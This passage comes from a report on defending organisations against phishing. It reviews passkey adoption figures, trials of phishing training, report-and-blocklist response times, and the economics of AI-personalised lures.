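| Organisations that have deployed passkeys for staff or are doing so, including pilots | 68% |
| Organisations whose staff mostly log in with passkeys | 30% |
| Dashlane users' logins to Google that use a passkey | 28% |
| Dashlane users' logins to PayPal | 18% |
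| Dashlane users' logins to Amazon | 17% |
| Dashlane users' logins to eBay | 8% |

Many more people have a passkey than regularly log in with one. The Dashlane figures are probably the better guide to behaviour, because they come from actual logins between July 2025 and June 2026, while the surveys rely on what people remember. Even the Dashlane figures may overstate passkey use among the general public, since people who pay attention to security are more likely to use a password manager.

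At 57% of the organisations in the FIDO Alliance's report, staff mostly logged in with a password, either alone or with a code or an app notification. The report's summary attributes this figure to organisations that have already deployed passkeys, but the detailed results appear to cover all 1,400, so the share may be lower among those that have deployed them. Among organisations that had begun a rollout, 32% reported fewer phishing incidents. That is a weak test of passkeys, because many of these organisations still accept passwords and there was no comparison group.

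Knowing about passkeys isn't enough to make people switch. In one survey of security professionals, 87% were familiar with passkeys, yet 43% still logged in to work with a password (Pogorelec, 2026, *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*).

The British government is adding passkeys to GOV.UK One Login, which has more than 23 million users (Jadhav, 2026, *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*). Yahoo Japan's owner has given users until spring 2027 to switch to passkeys, a deadline that Muncaster describes as rare. Requiring passkeys matters more than offering them, because an optional passkey leaves password login available.

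### What training achieves

Many organisations rely on training to protect staff who still use passwords. The strongest evidence on whether it works comes from a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing sent to 19,789 employees in 2023 (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025).

Each employee received one email a month and belonged to one of five groups for the whole trial. In the control group, anyone who clicked the link saw an error page. In the other four groups, anyone who clicked saw a training page, which was either general or about the email they had just fallen for, and either plain text or an interactive exercise.

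Averaged over the ten lures, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups, so training prevented about 17 clicks per 1,000 emails. The difference is statistically reliable but small compared with the effect of the lure. 1.8% of employees clicked on a message about a suspended Outlook account, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

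The training had little effect partly because few people received much of it. Only employees who clicked a phishing link saw the training page, and more than half of the visits to it lasted less than ten seconds. Employees who had finished an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Those who had finished several plain-text sessions were more likely to click. The annual security course made no detectable difference, since employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it almost a year earlier.

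Other long studies also found little benefit from training. Ho and colleagues cite *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month experiment with about 14,000 employees at one company, in which people who received training after a click did slightly worse than those who received none.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, examined 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a US university between 2016 and 2020. Staff who clicked on one email, and were then shown a training page, clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for everyone else. Most of that gap exists because some people are generally more likely to click. After adjusting for this, the team estimates that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking again by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. One possible reason is that people learn that clicking has no consequences.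 Training pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report phishing largely removed the effect.

None of these three studies tested AI-written lures. Hydari and colleagues' data end in 2020, and Ho and colleagues used standard templates from the security company Proofpoint. In Braunschweig, AI personalisation raised the click rate by about 4.5 percentage points over generic emails sent to similar people. Training in San Diego lowered the click rate by 1.7 points. The workforces differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that this kind of training would not cancel out the increase from personalisation.

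*Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) describes a pilot of training against AI-assisted phishing, in which 51 students took a 25-question quiz after half an hour of learning. Because a quiz tests knowledge, it can't show how people will handle phishing in a full inbox. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work in which quiz scores improved after training but fell back within four to five months.

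They conclude that an organisation with limited money would probably do better to spend it on technical measures. Besides hardware security keys, they suggest password managers, which fill in a password only on the domain where the user saved it. This gives some of the protection of a passkey, though a determined user can still copy the password into a fake page.

### Counting leaked passwords and reports

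Pistachio, which sells phishing simulations, argues in *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* that click rates are the wrong measure of progress, because a falling rate may only mean that staff have learned to recognise the same few templates. It recommends also counting how many people hand over their credentials and how many report the email.

The 2.47 million simulated attacks mentioned earlier are the total Pistachio sent to 1,288 organisations, but the findings of this analysis come from the 648 with a full year of records, which had 123,692 users. Clicks peaked about six months into the programme, when the tests were hardest and most frequent. Between then and the twelfth month, clicks fell by 27%, leaked credentials by 41% and reports by 19% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*).

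Pistachio highlights that by the end, users reported emails 1.8 times as often as they clicked, up from 1.3 times at three months. After the peak, though, both reports and clicks fell, and the ratio rose because clicks fell faster. Users also received 20% fewer simulations each at twelve months than at six. If the published declines are counts per user, reports per email hardly changed and clicks per email fell by only about 9%.

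The study can't show that training caused any of this, because it had no control group and the organisations and users at each stage were not exactly the same. Pistachio also doesn't say whether AI wrote any of its lures. Pistachio's argument for measuring leaked credentials is sound, because they are closer to what the attacker wants than clicks are. Only 1.57% of users gave up credentials in their first simulation, while 26% to 41%, depending on the department, clicked at least once during the year.

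### How quickly a report can stop an attack

One person's report of a phishing email can protect others who would have fallen for the lure. If a security team confirms that the email is phishing, it can delete the same message from every other inbox and block the link. The table shows how long each kind of response takes.

| Response | Time | Source and period |
|---|---|---|
| Employees report a new campaign | A few minutes after launch | *Phishing in Organizations*, 2019–2020 |
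| Staff deal with one phishing email | 23.2 minutes on average | Osterman Research, 2025 |
| Someone detects the phishing site | Almost 9 hours after the first victim | Oest and colleagues, 2018–2019 |
| A blocklist adds the phishing domain | Median of 16.3 days after registration | Lim and colleagues, 2021–2024 |
| The domain's registration ends | 11.5 days after blocklisting on average | Lim and colleagues, 2021–2024 |

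These times start from different events, so they don't add up to a single timeline. They suggest that a company with alert staff could remove a message within about half an hour, while blocklists take hours or days. A quick report inside one company doesn't help the attacker's other targets unless someone passes the address on. *From Victims to Defenders* treats such manual reports as an effective way to speed up blocklisting.

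An organisation doesn't need many people to report a phishing email. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff reported 5.6% of the simulated emails. If each person decided independently, a message sent to 50 of them would have a 94% chance of being reported at least once. In practice, much of the reporting comes from a small group. People who had reported one email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for those who had not. A department without these habitual reporters could therefore miss a message. More reporting also creates more work, since staff report harmless emails too.

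### When every message is different

Personalised lures could weaken reporting as a defence in two ways. If every recipient gets a different email, a report about one doesn't directly identify the others, so habitual reporters might protect only themselves. People may also report less when an email is more personal, as Francia and colleagues' survey suggested. No published experiment appears to have measured how much either effect slows a real response.

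A security team that receives one report of a phishing email could search its mail records for the same sender or link domain and find other lures, even if their text is completely different. This depends on attackers reusing senders or domains. Czybik and colleagues assume that an attacker reuses domains across victims to avoid registering too many, and their own campaign reused its invented senders. If a domain sends 100 lures to one company before filters flag it, the first report could expose the other 99.

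Personalising an email with AI cost Czybik and colleagues about $0.03. A $1 domain shared by 100 emails adds $0.01 per email, but an attacker who used a new domain for every email would pay about $1.03 for each one. At Braunschweig's 10.4% click rate, each click would cost about $9.90, roughly three times what it earns at the median conversion rate in Heiding and colleagues' profit model. AI has cut the cost of varying the text, but not the cost of varying the domains. Attackers who send from hacked accounts and put their pages on free hosting services avoid the domain cost, and a security team can't simply block a hosting service that the organisation's staff also use for work.

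Czybik and colleagues also recommend reducing the public information that anyone can link to an email address. Their results suggest that removing some of it would achieve little, because people with the shortest profiles clicked twice as often as those with the longest. To force attackers back to generic phishing, an organisation would have to remove nearly all of it, which is hardly possible for a university whose researchers need to be found.
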